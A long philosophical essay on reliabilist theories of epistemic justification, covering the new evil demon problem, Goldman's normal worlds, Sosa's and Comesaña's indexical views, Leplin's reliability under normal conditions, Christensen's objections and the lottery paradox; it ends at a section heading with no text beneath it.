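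Graham points out that our general beliefs probably contain unnoticed contradictions. If they do, no possible world fits all of them, so there are no normal worlds and, it seems, no justified beliefs. A defender could drop just enough beliefs to restore consistency. But when two beliefs conflict, we can drop either one, and our choice could change which worlds count as normal and therefore which beliefs count as justified.

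Graham also doubts that justification should depend on human opinion at all, and asks whether animals would have lacked knowledge if humans had never existed. A defender could reply that we can apply our standard to a world without people, just as we can say that a mountain was 3,000 metres high before anyone invented the metre. This reply allows animals to have knowledge in such a world, but it doesn't explain why our opinions should be the standard for an owl's beliefs about mice.

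### Clairvoyance waves

Goldman raised several of these difficulties himself in 1988. He also described a counterexample, which he credited to Stewart Cohen, and concluded that "it seems wise to abandon the normal-worlds version of reliabilism". Imagine a world where clairvoyance waves carry information about distant things, much as light and sound waves do. The people there, whom Graham calls aliens, have feelings of clairvoyance that respond to these waves. One of them, Zia, feels that there is a river behind the next hill. There is one, and she has the feeling because waves from the river have reached her.

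Goldman thought that beliefs like Zia's could surely be justified. But the normal-worlds theory implies that Zia's belief is unjustified, because worlds with clairvoyance waves don't fit our general beliefs, and clairvoyance is unreliable in the worlds that do. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some critics found it hard to accept that clairvoyance could never justify a belief, even in a world where it works as well as sight does here.

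The theory can count some of the aliens' beliefs as justified. If Zia has kept a record of her feelings and infers from it that she can trust them, her belief rests partly on induction, which is reliable in normal worlds. Goldman makes the same point about people who learn that wishing works. The counterexample therefore needs someone who trusts clairvoyance as directly as we trust our eyes, such as a small child in Zia's world. A human child can be justified in believing there is a river ahead without having checked how often her eyesight is accurate, and it is hard to see why we should ask more of the alien child.

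A defender might describe Zia's process more broadly, as detecting things by energy that travels from them to the body. Sight also fits this description, so the process would be reliable in normal worlds. But the description covers both a good look at a mountain goat and a distant glimpse of one, two cases Goldman wanted to distinguish. The only reason to choose it here is that it gives the right answer about Zia.

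Alston has a similar counterexample. In his world, people form beliefs from spontaneous trains of fantasy just as we form them from perception. An indulgent deity makes these beliefs generally true and prevents them from contradicting one another on a large scale. The people are born with this tendency, and their experience rarely gives them reason to doubt the beliefs. Alston thinks a reliabilist who denies that the beliefs are justified is being a chauvinist about normal worlds. But anyone who thought Otto's belief was unjustified will probably disagree with Alston, because in both worlds a powerful being makes the facts follow people's beliefs. Zia's case is a stronger counterexample because her beliefs follow the facts, as ours do when we see.

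Zia also counts against actual-world reliabilism. As Graham observes, her kind of clairvoyance doesn't exist in our world and wouldn't be reliable if it did. There could be good ways of forming beliefs that nobody in our world has, and a theory that measures reliability only in our world can't count them as good.

In 1988 Goldman replaced the normal worlds with the believer's own world and the worlds close to it. Alston reports this as Goldman's new account of strong justification. Including close worlds keeps a few lucky uses from making a method count as reliable. On this account Zia's belief is justified, but Vicki's is only blameless.

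Even the verdict on Vicki depends on what makes one world close to another, which Alston says is still a problem. If kidnappers put an ordinary woman in a vat last night, a world where they failed seems very close to hers, and her sight works there. But if everyone has always been in a vat, as in Vicki's world, there may be no close world in which sight works.

### "Here", "I" and "actually"

Measuring reliability in the believer's world gives the expected verdict on Zia but not on Vicki, and measuring it in our world does the reverse. In *Reliabilism and intellectual virtue* (1991), Ernest Sosa proposed that we use both, because justification is relative to an environment. His account rests on the notion of an intellectual virtue, which is a disposition to get things right about a certain range of subjects, in certain conditions, in a certain environment. For example, someone may tend to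 be right about the colours and shapes of objects at arm's length, in good light, on the surface of the earth. A person can have such a virtue without being in that environment, just as a strong swimmer keeps her ability to swim while she is on dry land. Vicki's beliefs are therefore justified relative to our environment but not relative to her own.

This also separates Vicki from other victims who are merely blameless. Sosa describes a man who has the visual experience of a round white snowball but believes he is looking at a black cube of coal, because demons have made the link between his experiences and his beliefs random. He may have no way of discovering this, but something is still wrong with how he forms beliefs. He would do no better in our environment, whereas Vicki would do as well here as Norma.

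By 2003 Sosa had given the two kinds of evaluation separate names. As Graham sets them out, a belief is apt-justified if it comes from an intellectual virtue reliable in the believer's world, and adroit-justified if it comes from one reliable in our actual world. The last row of this table is for Zia's counterpart in a world where everyone is in a vat. A computer gives this counterpart the feelings that clairvoyance waves give Zia.

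| Believer | Apt-justified (reliable in the believer's world) | Adroit-justified (reliable in our world) |
|---|---|---|
| Norma | yes | yes |
| Vicki | no | yes |
| Zia | yes | no |
| Zia's counterpart in a vat | no | no |

For Sosa, "our actual world" is an indexical, an expression like "here" or "I" whose reference depends on who uses it and where. It refers to the world of whoever is speaking or thinking. When we say that Vicki's beliefs are adroit-justified, we are right, because her way of forming them is reliable in our world. But if Vicki says the same of her own beliefs, "our actual world" refers to the world of the vats, and her claim is false. Graham thinks this result is wrong, because Vicki seems right to call her perceptual beliefs justified. Sosa could answer that she is wrong about most of her circumstances anyway, but he was trying to respect the verdict that her beliefs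 are justified, and it would be odd if everyone but Vicki could state that verdict truly.

The mismatch is reversed for the aliens. Zia can truly call her clairvoyant beliefs adroit-justified, but we can't. Sosa could reply that we can still truly call them justified in one sense, because they are at least apt-justified. Graham answers with an alien in a vat, a counterpart of Zia who can't detect that anything is wrong and trusts her feelings just as Zia does. If Vicki's beliefs are justified, the counterpart's seem to be as well, but they are neither apt- nor adroit-justified.

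The way clairvoyance works in Zia's world seems to count in the counterpart's favour, though that world is neither the counterpart's nor ours. Sosa could add a third kind of justification for beliefs that come from processes reliable in Zia's world. But if we may pick any world we like, we can also pick Otto's, where wishful thinking is reliable, and justify almost anything. We need a reason to measure the reliability of the counterpart's process in Zia's world instead of Otto's. Faria (2017) compares indexical reliabilism with the view that processes should be reliable in normal conditions, and judges the second more plausible.

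Juan Comesaña developed the indexical idea in 2002. On his theory, a belief is justified if and only if it comes from a process that is "actually reliable". He drew on David Lewis's remark about the word "actually". In "If Maria had a dog, she would walk more than she actually does", the word refers to the speaker's world. In "If Maria had a dog, she would actually enjoy her mornings", it refers to the imagined world with the dog. So the claim that Vicki's beliefs come from an actually reliable process can mean that the process is reliable in our world, which is true, or in hers, which is false. Comesaña concluded that the argument against reliabilism rests on an equivocation. It reaches an absurd conclusion only on the second reading, where it is false that Vicki is as justified as we are.

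He preferred this to distinguishing two senses of "justified", because a word can have one meaning and still refer to different things, as "here" does. To get both readings from one meaning, he used Robert Stalnaker's two-dimensional semantics, which associates a sentence with two propositions. One is the proposition the sentence expresses as we use it, with "actually" referring to our world. The other, the diagonal proposition, is true at a given world if and only if the sentence would be true if someone in that world used it.

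Ball and Blome-Tillmann, in *Indexical Reliabilism and the New Evil Demon*, show that these two propositions can't give Comesaña what he needs, which is one reading of "Vicki's beliefs come from an actually reliable process" that is true in our world and another that is false in our world. The diagonal proposition is true in our world if and only if the sentence says something true when we use it here. It does, since perception is reliable here, so the diagonal proposition is true in our world too. By definition, the two propositions can differ in truth value only at worlds other than the speaker's.

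Comesaña could get his two readings from Lewis's remark alone, by saying that "actually" has two senses. But then "justified" is ambiguous after all, and he loses the advantage he claimed over other theories. *A Challenge for Indexical Reliabilism* similarly concludes that the theory threatens to collapse into one with two concepts of justification until someone identifies a linguistic mechanism that prevents it. Goldman had already doubted in 1993 that ordinary people judge beliefs relative to different circumstances in the way Sosa's distinction requires.

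Switching between worlds also fails when the deceived person and the speaker are in the same world. Ball and Blome-Tillmann use the example of Mr Anderson from the film *The Matrix*, who escapes from his vat. He thinks his former beliefs were as justified as his present ones, and the puzzle about reliabilism arises for him as it does for us. But his former self lived in the same world as he does now. If we changed the condition to "actually reliable here and now", he would speak truly if he called his former beliefs justified. But if he had called his beliefs justified while still in the vat, he would have been wrong, just as Vicki is on Sosa's view.

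A reliabilist may accept two concepts of justification, as Sosa did. Ball and Blome-Tillmann object that justification is supposed to bear on what people ought to believe. If Vicki's belief is justified in one sense and unjustified in another, someone who wants to know whether she may hold it gets no answer. On the indexical theory, this person is confused, like someone who hears one diner say "I'm hungry" and another say "I'm not", and thinks they disagree. Ball and Blome-Tillmann find it uncharitable to treat the whole debate about Vicki as this kind of confusion. They think she is blameless but not justified.

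The objection about meaning is mainly a problem for Comesaña, because Sosa never needed a single meaning. Zia's counterpart is a problem for both, since her process is unreliable on either reading.

### Approved lists

In 1992 Goldman returned to the last of his 1979 suggestions and made it into a theory of how people attribute justification. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it approved-list reliabilism and describes two stages. People first form opinions about which belief-forming processes are reliable, by observing or inferring how the processes perform in the actual world. They store these opinions as mental lists of approved and disapproved processes. When they later judge a belief, real or imaginary, they consult the lists. They count the belief as justified if its process is on the approved list or closely resembles one that is, and as unjustified if its process is on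 the disapproved list.

Someone who hears about Vicki recognises that she forms beliefs by perception, which is on the approved list. Perception stays on that list even though we are told it is unreliable where she lives. Likewise, wishful thinking stays on the disapproved list even after we hear that a demon makes Otto's wishes come true. Norman's clairvoyance may not be on either list, but it resembles extrasensory perception, which many people disapprove of. This account is psychologically plausible, because people often keep judging as they usually do when someone describes an exotic exception.

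Zia's case is a harder test. If clairvoyance resembles extrasensory perception closely enough for people to condemn Norman's belief, they should condemn Zia's too, but Goldman thought that beliefs like hers were surely justified. The explanation may well be that talk of waves makes her power sound more like hearing, but the theory then needs a measure of resemblance that we can apply before we know people's verdicts. Without such a measure, a defender could explain any verdict by saying that the listener noticed the right resemblance.

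Even if the theory predicted every verdict correctly, the verdicts could still be false. In the prescientific culture that Goldman described in 1988, astrology is presumably on everyone's approved list, so the astrologer's neighbours call his predictions justified, while we call them unjustified. The theory explains both judgements without showing which is correct.

The Stanford Encyclopedia describes two ways of turning the idea of an approved list into a theory of when judgements about justification are true. On a contextualist version, someone who calls a belief justified speaks truly if and only if the process that produced the belief is on the speaker's own approved list. The astrologer's neighbours are then right to call the astrologer's beliefs justified, and we are right to deny it. On a relativist version, the list that matters belongs to whoever is assessing the statement, so the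 neighbours' claim is true as they assess it and false as we assess it.

The contextualist version handles Vicki's claims about herself better than Sosa's theory does. She thinks her eyesight has been reliable, so perception is on her list, and she speaks truly when she calls her beliefs justified. But the contextualist version gets this result by replacing reliability with opinions about reliability. In a community that approves of astrology, people would speak truly if they called astrological predictions justified, however often the predictions failed.

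A reliabilist could instead keep simple reliabilism as the theory of justification and use the lists only to explain why people disagree with it. On this view, Vicki's beliefs are unjustified, and people call them justified because perception is on their approved lists. This explains the supposed mistake better than an appeal to blamelessness does, because it also explains why Vicki seems better off than Walter. Nobody approves of having technicians implant one's beliefs. A reliabilist who thinks that people are right about Vicki must also explain what makes it correct to put perception on the list. The natural answer is that perception is reliable, but then the reliabilist has to say in which situations it is reliable.

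## Trusting an unreliable book: Leplin's reliability under normal conditions

Jarrett Leplin answered in 2007 that a process has to be reliable in the conditions normal for it. His book *A Theory of Epistemic Justification* (2009) expands the theory and applies it to scepticism, intellectual virtue and other topics. The theory combines a new definition of reliability with a distinction between a justified belief and a person who is justified in holding it. Either part could explain why Vicki's belief about the duck seems justified, and commentators have credited Leplin with both explanations.

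### Never wrong in normal conditions

Leplin defines a reliable method as one that "wouldn't produce or sustain false beliefs in normal conditions" (quoted in Christensen 2007, *Three Questions about Leplin's Reliabilism*). Christensen points out that "wouldn't" means never here, whereas Goldman required only a high ratio of true beliefs to false ones. Normal conditions are typical of the situations in which the method is applicable, and people who use the method naturally presuppose them. When Norma looks at a duck, for example, she takes it for granted that there is enough light and that nothing is wrong with her eyes.

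In a passage from his 2009 book, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Leplin explains that normal conditions are those typical of occasions when a method is usable, whether or not anyone uses it then. His thermometer isn't usable in extreme conditions, so one that cracks in a furnace may still be a good thermometer. Ordinary perception fails in the dark. But normal conditions differ from method to method, and darkness is normal for recognising an owl by its call, though not by its feathers. Goldman's normal worlds were the same for every process, because he defined them by our general beliefs about the world.

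Norma's walk shows how Leplin's definition differs from Goldman's truth ratio. With 950 true beliefs out of 1,000, her way of looking is reliable by Goldman's measure, whichever 50 were false. On Leplin's definition, its reliability depends on the conditions in which she made the mistakes. If she made all 50 after dusk, her way of looking may be perfectly reliable. If she made even one in good light, with everything else normal too, it isn't reliable. Christensen doubts that ordinary methods can meet such a strict standard.

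A method's actual record can be a misleading guide to its reliability. Leplin allows that most of the beliefs a reliable method gives people could be false, if they happened to use it only in atypical conditions. And a method that has never gone wrong is still unreliable if it would have gone wrong on some normal occasion when nobody used it. Leplin therefore calls his theory a "subjunctive version of reliabilism" and compares it to Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. On Nozick's theory, you know by looking that there is a dog outside only if looking wouldn't have led you to believe it had there been no dog. But Nozick's test concerns situations close to the believer's own, while Leplin's normal conditions may be very different from the believer's.

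On this definition a justified belief can be false only when conditions aren't normal. If Maria's memory justified her belief that there was milk in the fridge, then a flatmate drinking it all at midnight has to count as an abnormal condition. The definition also makes it harder to explain why some justified beliefs are better justified than others. Goldman could say that a good look at a mountain goat is more reliable than a glimpse. But two methods that would never err in normal conditions are equally reliable by Leplin's test, so he seems to need another explanation.

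### Two bird guides

Leplin also distinguishes between a belief being justified and a person being justified in holding it. As Christensen describes it, a belief is justified only if a reliable method produces or sustains it. A person is justified in holding a belief if she has good reason to believe that it is justified in this sense.

Leplin illustrates the distinction with two readers, one who has good reason to trust an unreliable book and one who has no good reason to trust a reliable book. Suppose that Dora bought a guide to birds because a museum curator recommended it, but its compiler invented half the entries. Ed's guide contains no mistakes, but he trusts it only because he likes the heron on the cover. Both look up the coot and believe what they read about its eggs. Dora's belief is unjustified, since trusting her guide isn't a reliable method, but she is justified in holding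 it. Ed's belief is justified, but he isn't justified in holding it.

We can say that Dora is justified in holding an unjustified belief, although this may sound contradictory. We similarly say that a referee was right to award a goal, given what she saw, even if the ball never crossed the line.

Christensen notes that both of Leplin's questions are about beliefs that people actually hold. Leplin's distinction therefore differs from the older one between having a justified belief and merely being in a position to have one, as when someone has excellent evidence that coots can swim but has never thought about it. Dora's status also differs from Goldman's weak justification, which required only that the believer be blameless. Leplin rejects accounts of justification based on duty. The brainwashed Walter is as blameless as Dora, but he has no reason to think that a reliable method produced his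 belief. Leplin can therefore rank Dora above Walter, which Goldman couldn't do with weak justification.

Christensen agrees that blame is irrelevant. He imagines a clairvoyant who, whenever he starts to question his visions, itches so badly that he can think only of scratching. He also mentions people who wear foil hats to stop the government listening to their thoughts. He thinks none of these people are justified in their beliefs, even though they don't deserve blame.

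Small children are a harder case for Leplin. A three-year-old who sees a dog presumably has no reason to believe anything about how she formed her belief. Leplin requires only that she have good reason for such a belief, not that she hold it, but she probably fails even that requirement. Leplin can reply that her belief about the dog is justified even if she isn't justified in holding it, so he can still distinguish her from someone who guesses.

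### Norman at breakfast

Like Ed, BonJour's clairvoyant, Norman, has no reason to trust the reliable power that makes him believe the President is in New York. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the belief comes to him without even an experience like that of seeing the President there.

Beddor sets out two possibilities that BonJour considered. The first is that Norman believes he is clairvoyant and relies on this when he forms his belief about the President. But he has no reason to think that he has such a power, or that anyone could, so his belief in it is irrational, and so is the belief about the President that rests on it. The second is that Norman doesn't believe he is clairvoyant. In that case, as far as he can tell, he has no way of knowing where the President is, and he ought to dismiss the idea as an "unfounded hunch". BonJour concluded that in both cases Norman's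 belief about the President is "epistemically irrational and irresponsible, and thereby unjustified".

Simple reliabilism implies that this conclusion is false. Leplin can accept much of BonJour's reasoning and still call the belief justified. If clairvoyance would never mislead Norman in its normal conditions, his belief passes the test for beliefs. But on both of BonJour's possibilities, Norman has no good reason to think that a reliable method produced the belief, so he isn't justified in holding it. "Irresponsible" describes people, and Leplin can say that BonJour's only mistake was the inference he made with "thereby", from a fault in Norman to a fault in the belief.

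The same distinction applies to Srinivasan's example of Nour, who can't say why she thinks her host is racist. If she has no reason to trust her impressions of people, Leplin can say that her belief is justified but that she isn't justified in holding it. This would explain why philosophers who agree on every detail of her story can disagree about whether to call it a case of justification.

Leplin adds that a method justifies people's beliefs only if they use it intentionally. Norman may not be using a method when a belief pops into his head. If so, Leplin could deny that even the belief is justified, which fits the intuition that the hunch itself, and not just Norman, is at fault.

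### The weather in Palestine, West Virginia

Leplin didn't claim that reliabilism is a complete theory of justification. Still, he introduced the justification of persons to answer objections to reliabilism, so Christensen asks whether it is a reliabilist idea or a concession to reliabilism's opponents. Justification of this kind requires good reasons, and Leplin denies that a reason is good just because someone thinks it is. That excludes an extreme kind of internalism, but evidentialists can also distinguish good reasons from apparent ones. The requirement seems distinctively reliabilist because of what the reasons must support. Dora needs good reason to believe that her belief is reliably formed, whereas a simple evidentialist would ask whether she has good reason to believe that it is true.

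Usually the two requirements are met together, because evidence that a belief came from a reliable source is also evidence that it is true. Christensen therefore looked for a case in which someone has good reason to think that a belief is reliably formed but no good reason to think that it is true. He imagines a man who habitually believes and remembers what he reads in the *New York Times*, and who has good reason to think this a reliable method. The man reads a story there by the reporter Jayson Blair about visiting Jessica Lynch's family in Palestine, West Virginia, and comes to believe that it was sunny there that day. Later he learns that Blair never conducted the interview and made up the details, but he still believes that it was sunny.

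Most people would drop the belief, so Christensen has to explain why this man doesn't. Perhaps he is too fond of the *Times*. Or perhaps he fails to connect his beliefs, like someone who knows that she has a dentist's appointment on Tuesday afternoon and that today is Tuesday, but doesn't realise that the appointment is this afternoon.

The man still has good reason to trust his general method, since a reporter who invents stories is presumably an abnormal condition at the *Times*. So by Leplin's test, he seems to be justified in believing that it was sunny. Christensen thinks he plainly isn't, because he has no good reason to think the story was right about the weather. The same is true of someone like Ed, who trusts a book for irrelevant personal reasons. Christensen suspects that evidence of reliability matters in all these cases only because it is normally evidence of truth, and that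 it doesn't matter when it isn't.

Leplin could reply that the news that Blair had invented the story is a defeater. If a justified belief must be undefeated as well as reliably formed, the man has good reason to think that his belief is not justified, and he fails the test after all. But Leplin would then need an account of defeat, and Goldman's attempt at one faced serious problems. Leplin could also describe the method more narrowly, as trusting a story one knows to be invented, which nobody has good reason to think reliable. He would then need a rule for describing methods that we can apply before we know which verdict we want.

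Christensen grants that this is only one example, and that other examples might favour Leplin's test over the evidentialist one. But if Christensen's diagnosis is right, Leplin should remove reliability from his account of persons. The theory would then be reliabilist about beliefs and evidentialist about believers. Goldman once said that he wouldn't mind a "marriage of externalism and internalism", but Christensen raises the possibility that reliabilism would contribute too little to the combined theory.

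### Is the vat like darkness or like Dora's guide?

If a vat is an abnormal condition for sight, as darkness is, then the computer can deceive Vicki without making her sight unreliable. Her belief about the duck is justified for the same reason as Norma's, if careful looking would never mislead anyone in normal conditions. Carl's belief about the crane is unjustified, because hopeful glancing leads to mistakes even in good light.

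If the vat is instead like Dora's guide, Vicki relies on an unreliable source that she has good reason to trust. Her belief is unjustified, but she is justified in holding it. This fits BonJour's statement of the usual verdict, which is about how justified deceived people are rather than their beliefs. Norma and Vicki would be equally justified in holding their beliefs, which they weren't on Goldman's account of weak justification.

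The table assumes that Norma and Vicki both have good reason to trust their eyes, and that Norman's power counts as a method.

| Believer | Is the belief justified? | Is the person justified in holding it? |
|---|---|---|
| Norma | yes | yes |
| Dora | no | yes |
| Ed, Norman | yes | no |
| Vicki, if a vat is like darkness | yes | yes |
| Vicki, if a vat is like Dora's guide | no | yes |
| Carl, Walter | no | no |

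The Stanford Encyclopedia says Leplin's definition implies that deceived people's perceptual beliefs are justified, and its 2021 revision presents the new evil demon problem as a motivation for theories of this kind. But the passage it quotes from Leplin is about thermometers and darkness, not demons. Christensen, replying directly to Leplin, describes Leplin's treatment of delusion differently. He says that Leplin's counterpart to the deluded person is a reader with good reason to trust an unreliable book, and that the justification in this case belongs to the person. He also contrasts Leplin's approach with Goldman's attempts to solve the problem by measuring reliability in the actual world or in normal worlds.

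Leplin's stated aims agree with Christensen's account. He introduced normal conditions to avoid defining reliability by frequencies, which he thought led to paradoxes such as those about lotteries. He distinguished the justification of beliefs from that of believers to deal with the conflict between externalism and internalist intuitions. In the 2009 book he again uses the difference between a justified belief and believing justifiedly, this time to allow that victims of systematic deception could have justification, while a method that never errs might fail to provide it. So Leplin seems to answer the demon problem by holding that deceived people are justified in holding their beliefs.

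His definition of reliability nevertheless points towards the other answer. It allows a method to be reliable even if every actual use takes place in atypical conditions, which describes sight in Vicki's world if vats are atypical for sight. Vicki doesn't presuppose that she is in one. The comparison with darkness isn't perfect, though. When it gets dark, people notice and stop trusting their eyes, so in a clear sense sight isn't usable. Vicki notices nothing and keeps using her sight, as far as anyone can use sight in a vat.

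Leplin also may not be able to treat Vicki as he treats Dora, because Dora's reasons for trusting her guide come from outside the guide. She remembers the curator's recommendation and knows that curators tend to know about birds, and her memory and her knowledge of people are reliable even if the guide isn't. But anything Vicki could say in favour of her eyes, such as that they have served her well for years, rests on experiences that the computer gave her.

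Suppose a reason is good only if it comes from a reliable source. Then Vicki has good reason to trust her eyes only if her perception and memory are reliable in normal conditions despite the vat. But if her perception is reliable in that sense, her belief about the duck is justified too, and Leplin doesn't need the comparison with Dora. Suppose instead that a reason can be good even if its source is unreliable. Then Vicki's belief may well be justified, but her reasons are good independently of reliability, as evidentialists have always said about her. Leplin's distinction works better for someone the computer captured last night, after thirty years of seeing real ducks, because she has plenty of reasons from before her capture.

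Leplin holds that valid inference passes on justification. So if treating vats as abnormal conditions makes Vicki's belief that she is standing in a park justified, her conclusion that she isn't floating in a tank is justified too, even though it is false. Leplin would probably accept this. According to Christensen, he doesn't try to save ordinary beliefs while leaving us unjustified in rejecting the sceptic's stories. Christensen thinks that someone who gives up the right to reject them has "already lost the most interesting part of the game".

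### Wind chimes and a hypnotised student

Faria (2017), in *Dois exorcismos para afastar o novo génio maligno* ("Two exorcisms to ward off the new evil demon"), openly defends the view that the vat is an abnormal condition. He takes this view from Michael Bergmann and Graham, not from Leplin. Bergmann asks whether a cognitive mechanism is reliable in the environments for which it was designed, and he allows that the design can come from natural selection. Graham asks whether a process is reliable in normal conditions, which he understands in much the same way.

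If Vicki's beliefs are justified and only reliable processes produce justified beliefs, then a reliable process produces hers, which looks plainly false. Faria answers that this conclusion is true if "reliable" means reliable in normal conditions, because the two women use the same human capacities. He makes the same point about aliens like Zia, whose clairvoyance would be useless in our world but counts as reliable if it is reliable in conditions normal for aliens. If conditions with clairvoyance waves are also normal for Zia's counterpart in a vat, this account would count her beliefs as justified, which Sosa couldn't do in either of his senses.

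Richard Fumerton objected that this solution fails for a victim whom the demon designed. Suppose that a demon designed Delia to deceive her, and that her experiences are exactly like Norma's. Delia is nearly always wrong in the environment he designed her for, so her processes are unreliable in her normal conditions. On this solution, her beliefs are therefore unjustified, even if she later moves to our world, where most of them would be true. To an internalist, though, Delia seems just as justified as Norma.

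Faria replies by distinguishing subjective from objective justification. A belief is subjectively justified if it is an appropriate response to the person's evidence and she has no undefeated defeaters for it. It is objectively justified if it comes from a properly functioning part of the mind that responds to evidence in a way that is reliable in normal conditions. "Reliable" here means that, given the evidence and the proper functioning, the belief has a high objective probability of being true in those conditions. Faria's standard is looser than Leplin's because a high probability allows occasional mistakes.

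He supports the subjective requirement with the story of a student who missed a mathematics lesson on a theorem. Rather than repeat the lesson, the teacher secretly hypnotises the student and implants a belief in the theorem, using a procedure he carefully designed to implant true beliefs of this kind. The student is suddenly certain of the theorem but has no evidence for it. Faria judges the belief unjustified, although the procedure is reliable and works as it should. The student is in much the same position as Norman.

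To support the objective requirement, Faria describes a forest ranger who lives alone in the mountains with wind chimes outside his window. When he hears them, he believes that the wind is blowing. In a second version, the ranger doesn't realise that he has become too deaf to hear the chimes. He sometimes hallucinates them, and by coincidence the wind is blowing when he does. Everything seems the same to him in both versions, but Faria thinks that his belief has a much better standing in the first. An internalist can agree and say that the two versions differ in whether the ranger has knowledge, as with the two walkers who each saw a real pool. The example doesn't show that the deaf ranger is less justified.

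Faria uses these two kinds of justification to grade the three women. Delia's beliefs are only subjectively justified. Vicki's and Norma's are justified in both ways, but Vicki's environment is unfavourable. Norma's is favourable, so her beliefs can amount to knowledge. Faria's subjective justification is easier to have than the status Leplin gives to persons, because it doesn't require a reason to think one's method reliable. A child who sees a dog can have it, but the *Times* reader can't, since he ignores a defeater.

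The grading doesn't fully answer Fumerton. He complained that Delia seems to be as justified as we are. Faria still places her below Vicki, although neither woman could discover any difference between their lives. Faria also says that Delia's beliefs have something in their favour because she responds well to her evidence, but so does Vicki. An internalist will therefore ask why we need normal conditions to explain the verdict on Vicki, when her subjective justification alone might explain it.

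### A thermometer on the scalp

Beddor lists two main ways to define the domain of evaluation, by normality and by closeness to the believer's own situation. He thinks it is too hasty to abandon normality just because Goldman's 1986 definition failed. He suggests defining normal worlds separately for each process, as the worlds in which conditions are normal for that process to operate, so that a world can be normal for hearing but not for sight.

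He doesn't think this is enough to save reliabilism from cases like Norman's. In an example he adapts from Lehrer, a man called Truetemp has what he believes is routine brain surgery. Without telling him, the surgeon attaches a very accurate thermometer to his scalp and connects it to a device in his brain that turns the readings into thoughts. After leaving the hospital, Truetemp suddenly believes it is exactly 74.5 degrees outside. Hardly anyone can tell the temperature so precisely, and he has no reason to think he is an exception.

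Goldman's 1986 theory could rule out Norman's belief because people generally distrust clairvoyance, but it can't rule out Truetemp's in the same way because people have no general beliefs about devices like his. Appealing to normal conditions doesn't help either. If those are the conditions in which the device does what the surgeon built it to do, then it reports the temperature correctly in them, and Truetemp's belief would be justified if reliability in normal conditions were enough. Leplin's definition also seems to make the belief justified. But Leplin can add that Truetemp isn't justified in holding it, because Truetemp has no good reason to think that a reliable method produced it. Leplin's answer to cases like Norman's and Truetemp's therefore depends on his requirement of good reasons, not on his appeal to normal conditions.

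Beddor is more encouraged by recent theories of knowledge that use normality. On Daniel Greco's theory of 2014, a person knows something if she believes it because she is in a state that carries the information that it is so. A state carries the information that there is a duck if two conditions hold:

1. Whenever conditions are normal, the person is in that state only if there is a duck.
2. Conditions are in fact normal.

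Condition 1 is very close to Leplin's definition of reliability, so a reliabilist could say that justification requires only condition 1, while knowledge requires both conditions. Norma's experience of the duck meets both. If vats are abnormal, Vicki's experience meets only condition 1, which would explain why she can be as justified as Norma without knowing that there is a duck.

Greco's theory rules out knowledge whenever conditions are abnormal. Beddor and Carlotta Pavese proposed a more lenient theory in 2020. On their theory, a belief is knowledge if it is true in every situation where the person forms the same belief by the same process and conditions are at least as normal for that process as they actually are. On a misty morning, Norma can then know that there is a duck, as long as she would be right in mist that thick and in anything clearer. Vicki can't, because her actual situation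 is one of those that count, and her belief is false there. Even if a real duck wandered past the vat, she wouldn't know that there was one, since the computer could have given her the same experience in an equally abnormal situation with no duck.

All these theories depend on what makes conditions normal for a process. Beddor concedes that defining normality separately for each process may seem only to postpone that question.

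## An encyclopedia, a familiar face and a lottery ticket: testing Leplin's definition

Leplin defines a reliable method as one that never errs in normal conditions, those typical of its use and taken for granted by its users. Christensen tested this definition on two methods that nearly everyone trusts, and neither seems to meet it.

One of the methods is believing the *Encyclopedia Britannica*. Acknowledged experts typically write its articles, editors check them carefully, and readers presuppose all this. But careful experts and editors sometimes make mistakes. Suppose an article dates a battle to the 12th of May instead of the 21st because somebody swapped two digits and the editors missed it. A reader who believes the article has a false belief, although nothing abnormal seems to have happened. On Leplin's definition, believing the encyclopedia is then an unreliable method, so it has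 never given anyone a justified belief.

Christensen's other method is recognising an acquaintance by her face from 30 feet away. We typically do this in adequate light, with a good memory for faces, and without disguises, hallucinations or identical twins, but we still sometimes mistake a stranger for an acquaintance.

Leplin could add conditions to exclude swapped digits and then every other cause of error, but together they would amount to the condition that the article is right. Perhaps readers do presuppose that the encyclopedia is right about the battle, and it typically is right about such things. But if being right is a normal condition, it is trivial that the encyclopedia never errs in normal conditions.

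Christensen objects that this counts too many methods as reliable. Someone who consults a Ouija board, on which spirits supposedly spell out messages, presupposes that the board is right. If normal conditions are whatever a method's users presuppose, believing the board is a reliable method too. Leplin can exclude it by requiring normal conditions to be typical as well, since Ouija boards aren't typically right. But then the encyclopedia passes and the board fails only because of how often each is right. Christensen concludes that Leplin's definition is either too demanding or just a reworded statistical definition.

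### A hundred claims at 99%

Christensen isn't sure that a statistical definition would harm Leplin's wider aims. One of those aims was that a reliable method shouldn't guarantee false beliefs, and a statistical definition is compatible with that. For example, someone who believes several times a day that a ticket in a big lottery will lose could go a lifetime without one of those beliefs being false.

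The trouble comes from Leplin's principle that valid inference passes on justification. Suppose a reader takes 100 claims from 100 unrelated articles, and each claim independently has a 99% chance of being true. The chance that they are all true is 0.99^100, or about 37%. If she infers that all 100 are true, her inference is valid, but her conclusion is probably false. With a threshold of 90%, she can combine ten of the claims (about 90.4% likely to all be true) but not eleven (about 89.5%).

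The principle at stake is multi-premise closure. As Backes states it in *What Justifies Belief?* (2019), someone who is justified in believing each of several claims is justified in believing their conjunction, the claim that they are all true. Inferences from one premise don't raise the same problem, because whatever follows from a claim is at least as probable as the claim.

Goldman's 1979 theory keeps multi-premise closure in this case. Conjoining beliefs is perfectly conditionally reliable, since true beliefs always form a true conjunction. By his principle (6B), the reader's conclusion is justified if each of the 100 claims is, even though the conclusion is probably false. Anyone who holds a theory based on high ratios has to accept this result or give up multi-premise closure.

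Lotteries make the choice harder. In a fair lottery with 100 tickets and one winner, each ticket has a 99% chance of losing. If that is enough for justification, someone could be justified in believing of each ticket that it will lose. The chance that the first k tickets all lose is 1 − k/100, which is 50% for 50 tickets and zero for all 100. Given multi-premise closure, she is justified in believing that no ticket will win, although she knows one will.

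Henry Kyburg, who first described the lottery paradox in 1961, gave up multi-premise closure. Christensen is willing to do the same, though he realises that others aren't. Martin Smith points out in *What Else Justification Could Be* (2010) that Kyburg's solution still allows people to be justified in each of a set of beliefs that they know can't all be true. In another paper, Smith argues that we should keep closure and deny that the odds alone justify anyone in believing that a ticket will lose. Comesaña argues in *What Lottery Problem for Reliabilism?* (2009) that, contrary to the common view, lotteries cause no special trouble for reliabilism, although he agrees that they force us to look closely at how justification relates to probability.

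### One set of normal conditions or many

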